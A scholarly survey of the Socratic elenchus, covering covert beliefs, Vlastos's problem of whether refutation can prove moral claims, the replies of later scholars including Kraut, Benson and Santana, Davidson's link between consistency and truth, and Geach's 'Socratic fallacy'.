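In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Polus has been relying on what everyone else thinks. Socrates says that he is no good at taking votes and can produce only one witness for what he says, the man he is arguing with. He then says that everyone, Polus included, already thinks it worse to do wrong than to suffer it, and worse to escape punishment than to receive it. Polus answers that neither he nor anyone else believes this, and he also denies Socrates' claim that he and everyone else would choose to suffer wrong rather than do it.

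Socrates then starts his questioning again. Polus says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but grants that doing wrong is more shameful. From this admission Socrates derives the view Polus has just rejected, that doing wrong is worse. In Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates ends by declaring that he was right about what Polus would prefer, and Polus replies, "That is the conclusion."

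Vlastos called a belief covert when we ascribe it to someone because it follows from his other beliefs, though he denies holding it. Benson calls this an "expansive" conception of belief. Usually we judge what a man believes by how he is disposed to act, or by what he finds when he asks himself what he believes. By both tests, Polus does not believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Socrates ascribes the belief to him only because it follows from other things he believes. Benson adds that on this conception everyone has infinitely many beliefs and will never notice most of them.

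It is sometimes harmless to say that a person already believes what follows from her other beliefs. A woman who knows that a shop closes at five and that it is now six would agree at once that the shop is shut, and it seems natural to say that she believed so before anyone asked. Polus's case is different because when Socrates asks him whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it, he says no.

Socrates takes covert beliefs seriously. Plato has him warn Callicles that he must refute the claim that doing wrong with impunity is the worst of evils, or he will disagree with himself for the rest of his life. Socrates says he would rather have his lyre out of tune, or have any number of people contradict him, than be out of tune with himself. He speaks as if Callicles held this covert belief as fully as the opinions he defends aloud.

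### Believing both sides

Socrates does not deny that Polus also believes what he says he believes. So Polus believes both that doing wrong is worse and that suffering wrong is worse. This leaves open which is his real value.

The expansive conception cannot answer this. Any two of the three statements that Charmides accepted entail the denial of the third. If he believes whatever follows from his beliefs, he has three covert beliefs:

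| Two things Charmides says | What he covertly believes |
|---|---|
| Temperance is always honourable; quietness is not | Temperance is not quietness |
| Temperance is quietness; temperance is always honourable | Quietness is always honourable |
| Temperance is quietness; quietness is not always honourable | Temperance is not always honourable |

Charmides therefore believes all three of his original statements and the denial of each. Socrates had as much right to tell him that he already thought quietness always honourable as to tell him that he already rejected his definition. The same goes for Polus. His view that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, together with the other premises of the argument, entails that doing wrong is not more shameful. Socrates could have called that conclusion Polus's covert belief and left his original thesis alone.

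Another, technical difficulty is that in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. If Polus believes that doing wrong is worse, it follows that either doing wrong is worse or the moon is a lyre. He also believes that doing wrong is not worse, so it follows that the moon is a lyre. Anyone with a single unnoticed contradiction would believe everything, and Socrates could ascribe any value to him. Counting only what follows from some consistent part of a person's beliefs prevents this. It rules out the conclusion about the moon but doesn't change the table, because each pair of Charmides' statements is consistent.

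Something other than logic has to pick out the real value. Brickhouse and Smith appeal to depth. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, they think that questioning often reveals that a person holds some moral beliefs more deeply than others, and that he then drops the shallower ones. They see a danger in this, since someone whose deepest beliefs were wrong would come out of a refutation worse than he went in. (Socrates, they say, is confident that people's deepest moral beliefs are right.)

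Some answerers may well have deep covert beliefs, but evidence for them is difficult to get. If the only sign that a belief is deep is that it survives the questioning, we cannot explain its survival by its depth. It might have survived because the answerer was embarrassed to give it up. Callicles suggests something like this when he says that Polus was ashamed to say what he thought and so granted that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. If so, the covert belief attributed to Polus rests on an admission he never believed. It would be better evidence if Polus turned down an offer to become a tyrant after the conversation, but this seems unlikely, since he has just held up Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedon, as an example of a happy man.

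### Recognising a belief

Benson infers that an answerer must recognise that he believes something before Socrates can use it as a premise. Polus says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but covertly believes the opposite. If a covert belief could serve as a premise, Socrates could have refuted him immediately by pointing out the conflict, yet he argues for several pages. Benson explains the long detour with Thrasymachus in the same way. The condition protects the answerer, because a questioner cannot simply announce what someone values and argue from that.

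The protection is weaker than it looks, though, because Benson does not require the answerer to admit what he recognises. Benson uses this point to defend Socrates' treatment of Protagoras. But a questioner who may decide that someone privately recognises what he denies can dismiss any denial. Socrates does not do this with Polus. After Polus rejects his announcement, Socrates argues only from Polus's own answers.

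It is also unclear what Polus recognises. In a note on Protagoras, Benson treats believing something as being committed to it, and "commitment" seems the better word for Polus too. Someone who accepts certain premises has to accept what follows from them or take one of them back. Polus can see this and still withdraw his admission that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and then nothing in the argument commits him to thinking it worse. A value, such as a mother's love for her son, does not usually disappear because the person who holds it withdraws a premise.

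When Socrates tells Polus what Polus believes, he is ascribing a value to him, and the argument shows that Polus has to accept it or change one of his answers. To say that Polus had discovered a value he already held, we would want something more from him, such as a confession that Archelaus had always made him uneasy and that he now understood why. His reply, "That is the conclusion," suggests only that he has followed the argument.

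### Beliefs that were never definite

Brickhouse and Smith have asked whether Socrates' answerers believe even their opening theses, given how quickly they drop them. Benson replies that many do not drop them quickly. Hippias holds on to his view of Achilles and Odysseus throughout the *Hippias Minor*, and Nicias defends his definition of courage through several refutations. In about half of the answers to questions such as "What is courage?", the answerer explicitly says that this is what he thinks. But Benson concedes that many of the beliefs are vague, and that people hold them with different degrees of conviction.

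Benson's main example is Laches, who first says that courage is endurance and then accepts that it is wise endurance. On the expansive conception, Laches probably believed the second definition beforehand, since he already thought that courage is noble and that foolish endurance is harmful. He himself thought he believed the first. Benson thinks Laches had no well-formed belief about what courage is.

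Questioning can reveal what a person already values, or it can lead him to form a value. If someone had asked Laches a week earlier whether it is courageous to be stubborn in a harmful and stupid cause, he would probably have said no. If so, Socrates helped him see a little more clearly what he already admired. But Laches seems to have had no settled view of the unskilled diver, whom he both admired and thought foolish. Had he gone on to decide how much skill matters to courage, he would have been forming a value, or at least finishing one, rather than clarifying one he already held. He might still have done it well, for reasons he could inspect and accept.

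To tell these cases apart, one would have to question the same person in different ways. If Laches gives the same verdict on stubborn fools regardless of the wording or the question before it, he probably held that view before the conversation. If his verdict on divers changes when Socrates first asks about a man who climbs into a well to save a child, the questions helped form it. The dialogues don't allow this test because Plato shows each conversation only once.

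Charmides' third definition of temperance, "doing one's own business", is even vaguer than the two Socrates has already refuted, and he heard it from somebody else. Benson describes him as desperate for an answer, unsure whether he believes this one or even what it means. But he thinks he believes it, and that is enough for Socrates. An answer can therefore satisfy the sincerity rule even if the answerer has hardly begun to live by it. Charmides' guardian Critias then takes over the definition and defends it through more than one refutation. Socrates learns far more about Critias than about Charmides by testing the same definition.

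## Whether refutation can prove a moral claim

Socrates sometimes treats a refutation as proof that he was right. Near the end of his argument with Polus in the *Gorgias* (479e), he asks whether he has not proved his claim that a wrongdoer is worse off than his victim, and worst off of all if he escapes punishment. But Polus granted the premises without argument, so Socrates has shown only that Polus's answers conflict. Vlastos used the name "the problem of the elenchus" for the question of how Socrates could claim to have proved more.

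Vlastos took most of his evidence that Socrates claims proof from the *Gorgias*. In a 2007 paper summarised in *Socratic Philosophizing*, Santana left that dialogue out to test whether Socrates makes the claim elsewhere. He looked for three signs that Socrates thinks he can prove a thesis false: Socrates says beforehand that he means to, says afterwards that he has, and expects the answerer to give the thesis up. An argument in the *Crito* has all three signs, and arguments in the *Euthyphro* and the first book of the *Republic* have the last two. Likewise, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation*, when Euthyphro's definition conflicts with other things he accepts, Socrates takes the definition to be false and asks for a new one. Socrates does not usually seem to consider whether one of the other things is false instead.

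### Vlastos's solution

Vlastos thought that Socrates could justify his claim with two assumptions, which together yield a third:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent with one another.
- (C) Socrates' moral beliefs are all true.

The derivation works by supposing that C is false:

1. Suppose that one of Socrates' moral beliefs, *f*, is false.
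2. By A, Socrates also has true beliefs that entail not-*f*.
3. So *f* conflicts with other things that Socrates believes.
4. By B, there is no such conflict.
5. So none of Socrates' moral beliefs is false.

(Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other only if the true beliefs in step 2 are moral beliefs, and A does not say that they are. Vlastos's critics soon noticed this.)

Given C, Socrates can claim to have proved something. He believes the premises he puts to Polus, so they are true, and so is whatever follows from them. If Polus takes a premise back, A implies that Polus has other beliefs from which the same conclusion follows.

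A is a remarkable assumption. Suppose a man believes that the number of stars is even when it is odd. His other beliefs need not entail that it is odd, so he could hold this false belief all his life without contradicting himself. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, remarks that a method for finding truth ought to work in any field of study. If A holds for beliefs about justice but not for beliefs about stars, moral beliefs must be special in some way. Perhaps everyone has some grasp of how to live, even if it is mixed with many errors.

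Socrates never argues for A. Vlastos thought Socrates believed it because it "proves true in his own experience": whenever people have denied his moral views, he has found that their other beliefs contradict the denial. Vlastos thought Socrates had the same kind of evidence for B, since he had argued about these matters for years without anyone finding a contradiction in his views. Vlastos also cited *Gorgias* 482a, where Socrates says that he only repeats what philosophy says, and that philosophy always says the same thing.

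C may seem an odd belief for a man who says he has no wisdom, great or small. In a separate essay, Vlastos replied that Socrates denies having certain knowledge but claims a fallible kind, gained by refuting people. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's review of *Socratic Studies* (1994), Vlastos's last collection, finds the evidence for this reading thin. Vlastos admitted that Socrates unambiguously claims moral knowledge in only one passage, where he tells his jury he knows that it is evil to do injustice and disobey a superior.

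### Kraut's reply that every proof has unargued premises

Richard Kraut replied to Vlastos in the same 1983 volume, arguing that there was no special problem to solve. Every argument has premises that the speaker does not argue for, because defending them would take further premises, and so on without end. If that ruled out proof, nobody would ever have proved anything. Socrates thinks he has proved his conclusions because he thinks his premises are true. Many of them are compelling at first sight, such as the premise that doing well and doing badly are opposites, and Kraut held that they need a defence only when someone gives a good reason to doubt them.

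Some premises have more support than that. In *Knowledge and Method in Socratic Thought*, Strong (1994) points out that Socrates frequently argues for a premise from a series of cases, as when he questions Charmides about writing, reading, wrestling and boxing. Vlastos held that such lists only explain what a general statement means. This fits a passage in the *Ion*, where Socrates says that a pilot knows best what to say to a ship's crew in a storm, and a doctor what to say to the sick, and concludes that the master of a craft knows best about its subject. Nobody could find a counterexample, since anyone who knew more about medicine than the doctor would be the real master of it. But Mark McPherran argued in 2007 that the cases in the *Charmides* are evidence for a generalisation, that speed is more admirable than slowness, which could be false. He seems to be right, because it is easy to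 imagine activities in which slowness is more admirable.

Santana defends Vlastos against Kraut by arguing that Vlastos wanted a general reason to trust the sort of premise Socrates uses, not a reason for every premise. Kraut's regress is a good answer only to the second demand. The first is fair when two people disagree about how to live and the premises are also about how to live. Socrates finds his premises obvious, but Polus finds it obvious that the tyrant Archelaus is happy, so we need some reason to trust one man's sense of what is obvious over the other's. Strong concludes that a refutation can justify a moral conclusion if its premises have support, but that Socrates often announces success when they have none.

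Kraut also attacked A and B directly. He thought it would be astonishing and arrogant for Socrates to believe A. Socrates has only a finite stock of arguments, so he cannot be sure of finding another each time an answerer withdraws a premise and asks to start again. When Socrates boasts that he can always produce one witness, the man he is arguing with, he may mean only that people's moral beliefs are fairly fixed and that he knows from experience what they will say.

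Kraut argued against B that Socrates is sincere when he says he is perplexed, so his moral beliefs cannot all be consistent. But a person may be perplexed because he has no answer, rather than two conflicting ones. The *Hippias Minor* comes closer to showing the conflict Kraut needs, because Socrates says there that he wavers over whether people who do wrong deliberately are better than those who do it unintentionally. Kraut did not think the inconsistency damaged Socrates' other arguments, since a proof about courage is no worse because the person who gives it has inconsistent beliefs about something else.

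### Induction and the missing moral premises

In 1984, Brickhouse and Smith argued that Socrates' experience could never support A. Each refutation shows him that someone's beliefs conflict, but A says that the person has *true* beliefs that entail the negation of the false one. Socrates could observe this only if he already knew which of the conflicting beliefs were true. After refuting a thousand people like Polus, he could conclude only that those who disagree with him about wrongdoing tend to contradict themselves. They might have been right about wrongdoing and wrong about the premises they granted. Kraut had made the same point in a note.

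*Socratic Philosophizing* observes that the objection does not affect B. If people have looked for contradictions in Socrates' moral beliefs for years and found none, that is some evidence that there are none.

Brickhouse and Smith also found that C does not follow from A and B. A consistent set of beliefs can contain a false one. Their example is a pair of beliefs, that Socrates is married to Xanthippe and that Socrates can fly. The first is true and the second false, but they do not contradict each other. In the same way, a false moral belief might be consistent with all of a person's other moral beliefs and conflict only with something non-moral. Suppose a doctor believes these three things:

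- It is wrong to treat a friend in a way that makes him more likely to die.
- It is right to bleed a friend who has a fever.
- Bleeding makes a feverish man more likely to die.

The second belief is false, and the other two entail its negation, so the doctor fits A. But his two moral beliefs conflict only when combined with the third belief, which is medical. His moral beliefs can therefore be consistent, as B requires of Socrates, even though one of them is false.

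Brickhouse and Smith tried four ways of repairing the argument and rejected them all:

| Amended assumption | Their objection |
|---|---|
| A1: Anyone with a false moral belief has true *moral* beliefs that entail its negation | Socrates sometimes uses non-moral premises to refute people |
| A2: Anyone with a false moral belief has true moral beliefs that entail its negation when combined with his relevant true non-moral beliefs | The moral beliefs alone may be consistent with the false one, as the doctor's are |
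| B1: All of Socrates' beliefs are consistent | There is no reason to think that Socrates has examined his non-moral beliefs so carefully |
| B2: Socrates' moral beliefs, and any non-moral beliefs he uses in refutations, are all consistent | Nothing in Plato supports this, and it greatly overestimates what questioning could achieve |

A2 and B2 together would yield C, as long as the relevant non-moral beliefs are among those that Socrates uses. Ronald Polansky defended B2 in 1985. When Socrates uses non-moral premises in an argument, they are consistent with his moral premises and conclusions, so he has the same sort of inductive evidence for B2 as for B. This seems a reasonable defence of B2, but it does not support A2. A2 is also about true beliefs, and no number of refutations could confirm it.

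Even if C were true, it would guarantee the truth only of moral premises that Socrates himself believes. Against Euthyphro, he uses the premise that the gods quarrel, which is not a moral claim and which he does not believe. It is one of several premises that Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates doubts or disbelieves. C could not guarantee the conclusions of arguments that rely on such premises.

### Polansky and the opinions most people accept

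Polansky had two further objections to C. First, if Socrates' moral beliefs are all true and he already believes the premises, he hardly needs the refutation to discover that the thesis is false. He would be passing on earlier results to the answerer, although Vlastos describes the elenchus as a search. Second, a single refutation yields a negative conclusion, such as that temperance is not quietness, while the convictions Socrates cares most about are positive, such as that one should care more for the soul than for the body.

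Polansky suggested that the premises might instead be endoxa, opinions accepted by most people or by the wise. Xenophon reports that Socrates argued from the most generally accepted opinions because he thought this made an argument safe. Vlastos had rejected the idea for three reasons, and Polansky answered each of them:

- Socrates never says that his premises are accepted opinions. Polansky replied that it would be foolish of him to say so while urging the answerer to speak for himself, and that it would rarely be necessary, since answerers seldom dispute the premises.
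- Socrates dismisses Polus's appeal to what everyone thinks. Polansky replied that Polus is appealing to common opinion about the conclusion, not about the premises.
- Socrates' own doctrines are too strange to follow from ordinary opinions. Polansky replied that ordinary premises can have very unusual consequences, and that the refutation of Polus is an example.

These replies show that Socrates could have argued from accepted opinions, but not that he would have proved anything by doing so, because a whole city can be wrong about a moral question. Most Athenians in 420 BC accepted slavery, and a good questioner could probably have refuted someone who opposed it by using other opinions he shared with his neighbours. Accepted opinions would give Socrates premises that few people dispute, which would help him persuade an answerer. Whether they would also bring him closer to the truth depends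 on how reliable common moral opinion is.

### Vlastos gives up most of his solution

Vlastos replied to Kraut in the same volume and conceded that, among the Socratic dialogues, only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for A. In the dialogues that Vlastos dated earlier, Socrates argues much as other philosophers do. He picks premises that he finds eminently reasonable and that the answerer firmly believes, and he sees no serious risk that the answerer will take them back.

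In Vlastos's revised account, Plato began to worry while writing the *Gorgias* about what justified these refutations, and supplied A as a "gift" to Socrates. He soon saw that Socrates' only evidence for A, his record of past arguments, was far too weak. Plato therefore lost faith in the elenchus, and in the *Euthydemus*, *Lysis* and *Hippias Major* he had Socrates propose theses himself and then criticise them. In the *Meno*, Plato introduced the theory of recollection, which holds that learning is remembering what the soul already knew. Vlastos thought this theory gave Plato a new reason to trust refutation. It would also explain why everyone has true beliefs about virtue.

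This account depends on Plato having written the dialogues in a particular order. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review mentions a 1989 study of Plato's style that puts them in a different order. Gentzler, in *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, also doubts that Socrates changed his method. In the *Charmides*, which Vlastos placed among the earlier dialogues, Socrates says he would examine his own opinions in the same way as Critias's, and for the same reason: to find out how things are.

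Gentzler's account of the *Hippias Major* suggests how refutations can make progress without proving anything. Socrates and Hippias want to know what the fine is. ("Fine" here translates *kalon*, the word that Charmides applied to temperance.) After Hippias's answers fail, they test a series of suggestions, most of which come from Socrates:

1. The fine is the seemly. But what is seemly makes things appear fine, and things can be fine without appearing so.
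2. The fine is the useful. But things can be useful for bad purposes.
3. The fine is what is useful for producing good. But then the fine is related to the good as a father is to his son, and it is hard to see how the fine could itself be good.
4. The fine is what gives pleasure through sight or hearing. But they can find no good reason for leaving out the pleasures of food, drink and sex.

The search fails, but by the end they know much more about what a good answer would have to explain, and they may have learned something about their own values. Speaking for an imaginary companion, Socrates suggests that they were ashamed to call the bodily pleasures fine only because most people don't think they are. Someone who noticed this about himself might still despise those pleasures, but he would know that he needed a better reason.

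### Surviving repeated tests

Several later scholars gave up the idea that a single refutation proves anything and looked at Socrates' whole career. In 1991 Brickhouse and Smith argued that his confidence comes from the many refutations he has conducted, in which people who tried to maintain moral views contrary to his always ended up yielding. On their account, he is also encouraged by how well his beliefs fit together and by the life he has led in accordance with them. He also treats the oracle at Delphi, and the divine sign that sometimes stops him from acting, as evidence that his mission is a moral one. Brown notes that Gentzler and Terence Irwin independently defended similar views. None of these scholars has to credit Socrates with A or B, because none claims that each refutation is a proof.

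In the *Gorgias* (509a), Socrates tells Callicles that he does not know how these things are, but that nobody he has met has been able to deny what he says without becoming ridiculous. Someone might speak this way about a theory that had survived many attempts to refute it.

The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the claim would be to be refuted if it were false. Suppose Socrates initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Suppose too that the claim would survive every conversation if it were true, but would have a one in five chance of being refuted in each conversation if it were false. If it survives ten independent conversations, Socrates should raise its probability to about 0.9. If the chance of refuting a false claim were only one in a hundred per conversation, he should raise it only to about 0.525.

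The lower figure may be closer. Socrates is far better at argument than most of the people he meets, so he might have won these conversations even if he had been wrong. The people he questioned were mostly Greek men of his own time, and if they shared a mistaken premise, he could have used it against all of them. The ten conversations would then provide little more evidence than one. In the *Euthydemus*, two brothers who teach argument, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, boast that they can refute anything anyone says, whether it is true or false. They too could have an unbroken record, but it would not be evidence for their own beliefs.

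Socrates' record would be better evidence if he had faced answerers who differed widely in upbringing and skill, and if he had sometimes lost. Plato gives him some strong opponents, but neither Protagoras nor Callicles provides the test he needs. Protagoras, who was among the most admired teachers in Greece, escapes one refutation by making a speech, and Callicles, who openly rejects conventional morality, stops answering sincerely.

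### Two people who agree

Santana tried to find support for the premises within a single conversation. In his dissertation, *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003), and a 2009 paper, he bases his argument on what he calls corroborative agreement. Socrates and the answerer disagree about the thesis, but both accept the premises. If both are aiming at the truth and saying what they think, their agreement gives each some reason to believe the premises. Similarly, if two people see a distant figure and each thinks it is Jones, each has more reason to think so than he would alone.

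Suppose that Socrates and the answerer are each right about such questions 70 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that each claim starts with a probability of 0.5. The thesis stays at 0.5, because one man affirms it and the other denies it. Each of two premises rises to about 0.84, because both men affirm it. They then discover that the thesis and the premises cannot all be true:

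| | Thesis | Each premise |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer's opinion alone, before the refutation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answerer's opinion alone, after it | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Both men's opinions, before the refutation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Both men's opinions, after it | 0.22 | 0.76 |

If only the answerer's opinion counts, a refutation casts equal doubt on the thesis and the premises. But when the questioner's opinion counts too, the thesis ends up probably false and each premise probably true, so Santana has found a real reason to blame the contradiction on the thesis.

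This is a surprising reason for Socrates to rely on, however, because it counts his own disbelief as part of the evidence against the thesis. An answerer who reasoned this way would be trusting Socrates' judgement as well as following his argument, yet Socrates tells the jury that he is not wise about the subjects on which he refutes people. He also tells Polus that he is no good at taking votes. Santana replies that agreement between two people sincerely looking for the truth is quite different from popularity. That is true, but two Athenians who both call temperance admirable may simply have had similar teachers. The argument also fails for premises that only the answerer believes, such as Euthyphro's premise that the gods quarrel, and for those that Thrasymachus grants to please the company.

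### Theses that contradict themselves

Michael Forster proposed in 2006 that some refutations need no independent premises, reviving Robinson's suggestion that Socrates sometimes means to show that a thesis contradicts itself. Nobody needs a further premise to refute the claim that Jones is a married bachelor, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Forster thinks that Socrates treats many of an answerer's related beliefs as part of what the answerer means by his thesis. On this view, the questions bring out these beliefs, and if the beliefs conflict, the thesis was contradictory from the start. Forster's evidence includes Socrates' joke that Euthyphro's statements are like the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which moved by themselves.

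If this is right, refutation does prove a thesis false, since a self-contradictory thesis is false whatever else is true. Brown reports that the interpretation has won few supporters, and it creates a problem for anyone who wants to prove moral claims. Suppose Charmides, after his refutation, decides that quiet behaviour is always admirable after all. He can then repeat that temperance is quietness, and since his related beliefs have changed, on Forster's account he now means something different by it. The refutation of his original claim does not apply to this new one. Socrates would have shown that Charmides' idea of temperance was confused at the time, which may be very useful to Charmides but does not tell anyone else what temperance is.

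### Davidson on consistency and truth

Vlastos's paper inspired Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language and mind, to ask whether making one's beliefs consistent could lead to truth. In *Plato's Philosopher*, Davidson warns that consistency alone is not much comfort, because some of our beliefs are almost certainly false and we do not know which. In making them consistent, we may discard a true belief as easily as a false one. But Davidson thought Plato eventually regained confidence in the elenchus, in a refined form, as a way of reaching truth through consistency.

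Davidson's theory of interpretation offers a reason for such confidence. A traveller who hears an entirely unfamiliar language has to work out at the same time what a speaker's words mean and what he believes. She can observe only what he says and does in various situations. If he might believe anything, countless translations would fit his behaviour equally well. She can make progress only by assuming that he mostly responds to the same things in the world as she does, that he mostly gets them right, and that his beliefs fit together reasonably well. For example, Lillehammer writes in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that someone who thinks Harry is a bachelor must also think that Harry is a man and is not married.

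Davidson called these assumptions the principle of charity. He thought that a creature the traveller could not interpret in this way would have no definite beliefs for her to discover, so the principle is not advice to be generous to strangers. If he is right, anyone who has beliefs at all must have mostly true ones. The theory is controversial, and Lillehammer grants it only to see what follows.

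Consistency then becomes a better guide to the truth, because truths never contradict one another. Suppose an Athenian wakes up convinced that today is a festival. He believes that the market is closed on festivals, but also that he has just bought fish there. He believes that his neighbour never works on festivals, but also that he can hear the neighbour's potter's wheel. He could keep his belief about the festival by giving up one belief from each pair. But if most of his beliefs are true, his belief about the festival is probably the false one, because it conflicts with both pairs. Removing conflicts this way will usually bring him closer to the truth.

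Davidson's claim is more modest than Vlastos's assumption A. It requires only that most of a person's beliefs be true and that many of them bear on one another, not that every false belief contradict a true one the same person holds. A false belief about the number of stars, or an isolated moral error, might therefore never be detected.

### What it would take for this to hold for values

Most of a person's beliefs could be true even if all his moral beliefs were false. Suppose he has 10,000 ordinary beliefs about people, weather and furniture, and 100 moral ones. If all the ordinary ones were true and all the moral ones false, 99 per cent of his beliefs would be true. To conclude that consistency leads towards true values, one needs a separate argument that most of his values are right.

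Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, argues that we cannot interpret someone without attributing desires and evaluations to him as well as beliefs, and that we have to draw on our own evaluations to do so. Two people can disagree about some values only if they already share many others, because otherwise neither could understand the other. He concludes that values are as objective as beliefs, but he does not mean that the same customs are right everywhere or that values exist as objects in the world.

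Lillehammer accepts that interpretation requires some shared values but doubts that they include the ones people most often argue about. The values every thinking agent must have are rather formal, such as being consistent and acting on what one judges best. Davidson himself places fairness, justice and social welfare at some distance from these, and expects people to disagree about them. Lillehammer notes that communists, liberals and the Taliban all believe in justice, but this agreement helps little unless there is some way to settle what justice requires.

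Davidson could reply that people who share the concept of justice also share criteria for applying it, so that if they disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake about the facts. Lillehammer sees three difficulties with this:

- The criteria may themselves involve values. Whether it is right to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good, and non-moral facts alone may not settle that.
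- People sometimes have to extend a concept to new cases, and there may be more than one reasonable way of doing so.
- Competent speakers dispute the criteria themselves.

In such cases there may be no determinate answer for a consistent person to reach. Laches and Nicias disagree in this way when Nicias refuses to call animals courageous. Both know what lions do, but only Nicias thinks courage requires knowledge. Questioning could make each general's beliefs about courage consistent without ending their disagreement.

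So for consistency to lead people towards true values, three things would have to hold. The moral questions at issue must have answers. Most of a person's beliefs about those questions must be true, not just most of his beliefs in general. And these true beliefs must be connected closely enough that a false one would conflict with them. Davidson's argument makes the second condition plausible for very basic values, such as that pain is bad. It is much less plausible for the question that divides Socrates, who thinks doing wrong is worse than suffering it, from Polus, who thinks the opposite. To understand each other, the two men must agree on a good deal about harm, advantage and what counts as wrongdoing. But they could agree on all of it, and each be consistent, and still disagree about which is worse.

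## The case that refutation shows only inconsistency

Vlastos, Kraut and Santana hold versions of the constructivist reading, on which an elenchus can show that a particular thesis is false and its denial true. They disagree about what entitles Socrates to call the thesis false. Benson defends the non-constructivist reading, on which an elenchus shows only that the answerer's beliefs are inconsistent, and so that he lacks the knowledge he claims. If Benson is right, Socrates does not need Vlastos's assumptions A, B and C, because he never claims to have proved the thesis false.

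### Benson's argument

Benson sets out his "Argument Against Constructivism" in four steps:

1. The only property Socrates requires of a premise is that the answerer believes it.
2. Socrates requires the same property of the thesis.
3. So Socrates recognises no difference in credibility between the premises and the thesis.
4. So Socrates does not take the refutation to show that the thesis is false.

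Benson does not object to the form of a refutation. A prosecutor can refute an alibi with a train ticket and a photograph because the jury has more reason to trust these than to trust the defendant. But when Socrates refutes Charmides, he has only Charmides' word for the thesis and both premises.

Benson offers three pieces of evidence for the first step. First, when Socrates comments on whether he may use a premise, he mentions only what the answerer believes, as when he discusses the unskilled diver with Laches. Second, the answerer's belief is the only property Benson finds that all the premises share. Other scholars have suggested that Socrates believes them all, that they are self-evident, or that they are common sense or the views of the wise, but Benson says each suggestion has an immediate counterexample. Third, Socrates examines anyone he happens to meet, and beliefs are the one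 thing everyone can bring to the conversation.

In a 1987 paper, which *Socratic Philosophizing* summarises, Benson reached the same conclusion by considering the purpose of a refutation. Socrates wants to convince the answerer of his own ignorance, so the answerer must be able to see for himself that the argument is sound. But because the answerer believes the thesis as well as the premises, he can see only that he has contradicted himself, not that the thesis is the false statement.

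Refutation would seem to show more than inconsistency when the answerer is much surer of the premises than of the thesis. Benson accepts that people hold beliefs with different degrees of conviction, but finds no evidence that Socrates gives this any weight.

### Does Socrates vouch for his premises?

The main evidence on the other side is Wolfsdorf's finding that Socrates believes every premise in most of his arguments against definitions. In the rest, Wolfsdorf adds, Socrates still believes the condition that the definition fails to meet. Socrates sometimes states such beliefs himself. In the *Charmides*, he "divines" that temperance is beneficial and good, and at the end he calls it a great good.

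Socrates also talks as if he wants to know whether the definitions are true. Charmides, who has borrowed a definition, asks whether it matters where he heard it. Socrates says it does not, because they should consider whether it is true, not who said it. In the *Lysis*, Socrates proposes an account of friendship himself, gets two boys to agree to it, and then suddenly suspects that it is false. He can hardly be testing the boys' wisdom when he doubts his own suggestion.

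Benson correctly replies that Wolfsdorf has not shown that Socrates thinks he *must* believe the premises for a refutation to succeed. But step 3 still does not follow from steps 1 and 2 without further evidence about what Socrates noticed, because a requirement is only a minimum. A college that admits anyone over eighteen need not think all its students equally able. Likewise, Socrates could require only that the answerer believe a premise and still notice that some premises are far more credible than others.

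Some of that evidence might come from the way Socrates words his conclusions, which Benson points out are often conditional. He tells Charmides, for example, that temperance cannot be quietness "at least according to this argument". In a reply to Benson, Wolfsdorf lists thirteen definitions that Socrates rejects without any such qualification. Wolfsdorf also cites an exchange in the *Protagoras*. Protagoras has agreed that each thing has only one opposite and that wisdom and temperance are distinct, but folly turns out to be the opposite of both. Socrates asks which of the two statements they should give up, just as a non-constructivist would. Then, without waiting for Protagoras to choose, he concludes that wisdom and temperance must be the same.

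Wolfsdorf thinks the conditional conclusions show that Socrates knew someone might still overturn his premises. If so, we would expect him to qualify his conclusions more when he is less sure of the premises, but Wolfsdorf admits that he found no clear correlation. The qualifications are therefore weak evidence for either reading.

The *Gorgias* is harder for Benson to explain, because Socrates says there that he has proved his claim. Benson answers that the dialogue is not typical, since it reads more like a defence of Socrates' own view than an examination of what Polus and Callicles know. He adds that even there Socrates shows only that their theses conflict with their other beliefs. This reading accounts for what Socrates achieves, but it accounts less well for his saying that he has proved his claim. A reviewer of *Does Socrates Have a Method?* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review was not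 persuaded that Benson had solved the problem, and noted that Socrates does not always insist on sincere answers.

Benson is probably right that a typical refutation, on its own, doesn't give the answerer enough reason to reject the thesis rather than another of his premises. He is less convincing about Socrates' intentions, since Socrates often seems to think he has learned that a definition is wrong.

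### From inconsistency to ignorance

On Benson's account, Socrates assumes that anyone who knows what courage is has consistent beliefs about it. Laches' beliefs about courage conflict, so he does not know what it is. Courage may still be wise endurance, because the conflict does not show which of his beliefs is false. Similarly, a witness who gives two different times for an accident does not know when it happened, but one of the times may be right.

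Passing the test would prove much less than failing it, since consistent beliefs can be false.

People can also know a good deal while having inconsistent beliefs. A historian may believe every sentence in her book and also believe that, like most long books, it contains a mistake somewhere. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet she knows a lot of history. Benson answers that Socrates means something stronger by knowledge than we ordinarily do, and that Plato uses the words for knowledge, wisdom and expertise interchangeably in these dialogues. If so, a refutation shows that someone is not an expert. But a mother who contradicts herself about what fairness is may still know, in the ordinary sense, that it would be unfair to punish one child for what his brother did.

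### The Socratic fallacy

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a mistake that scholars now call the "Socratic fallacy". Geach thought Socrates believed that nobody can know he is applying a word correctly unless he can define it, and that giving examples is no way to arrive at its meaning. Geach replied, "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms". People who agree on examples can look for a definition that fits them, and people who agree on a definition can use it to test examples. But if they can't start from either, they can't make progress.

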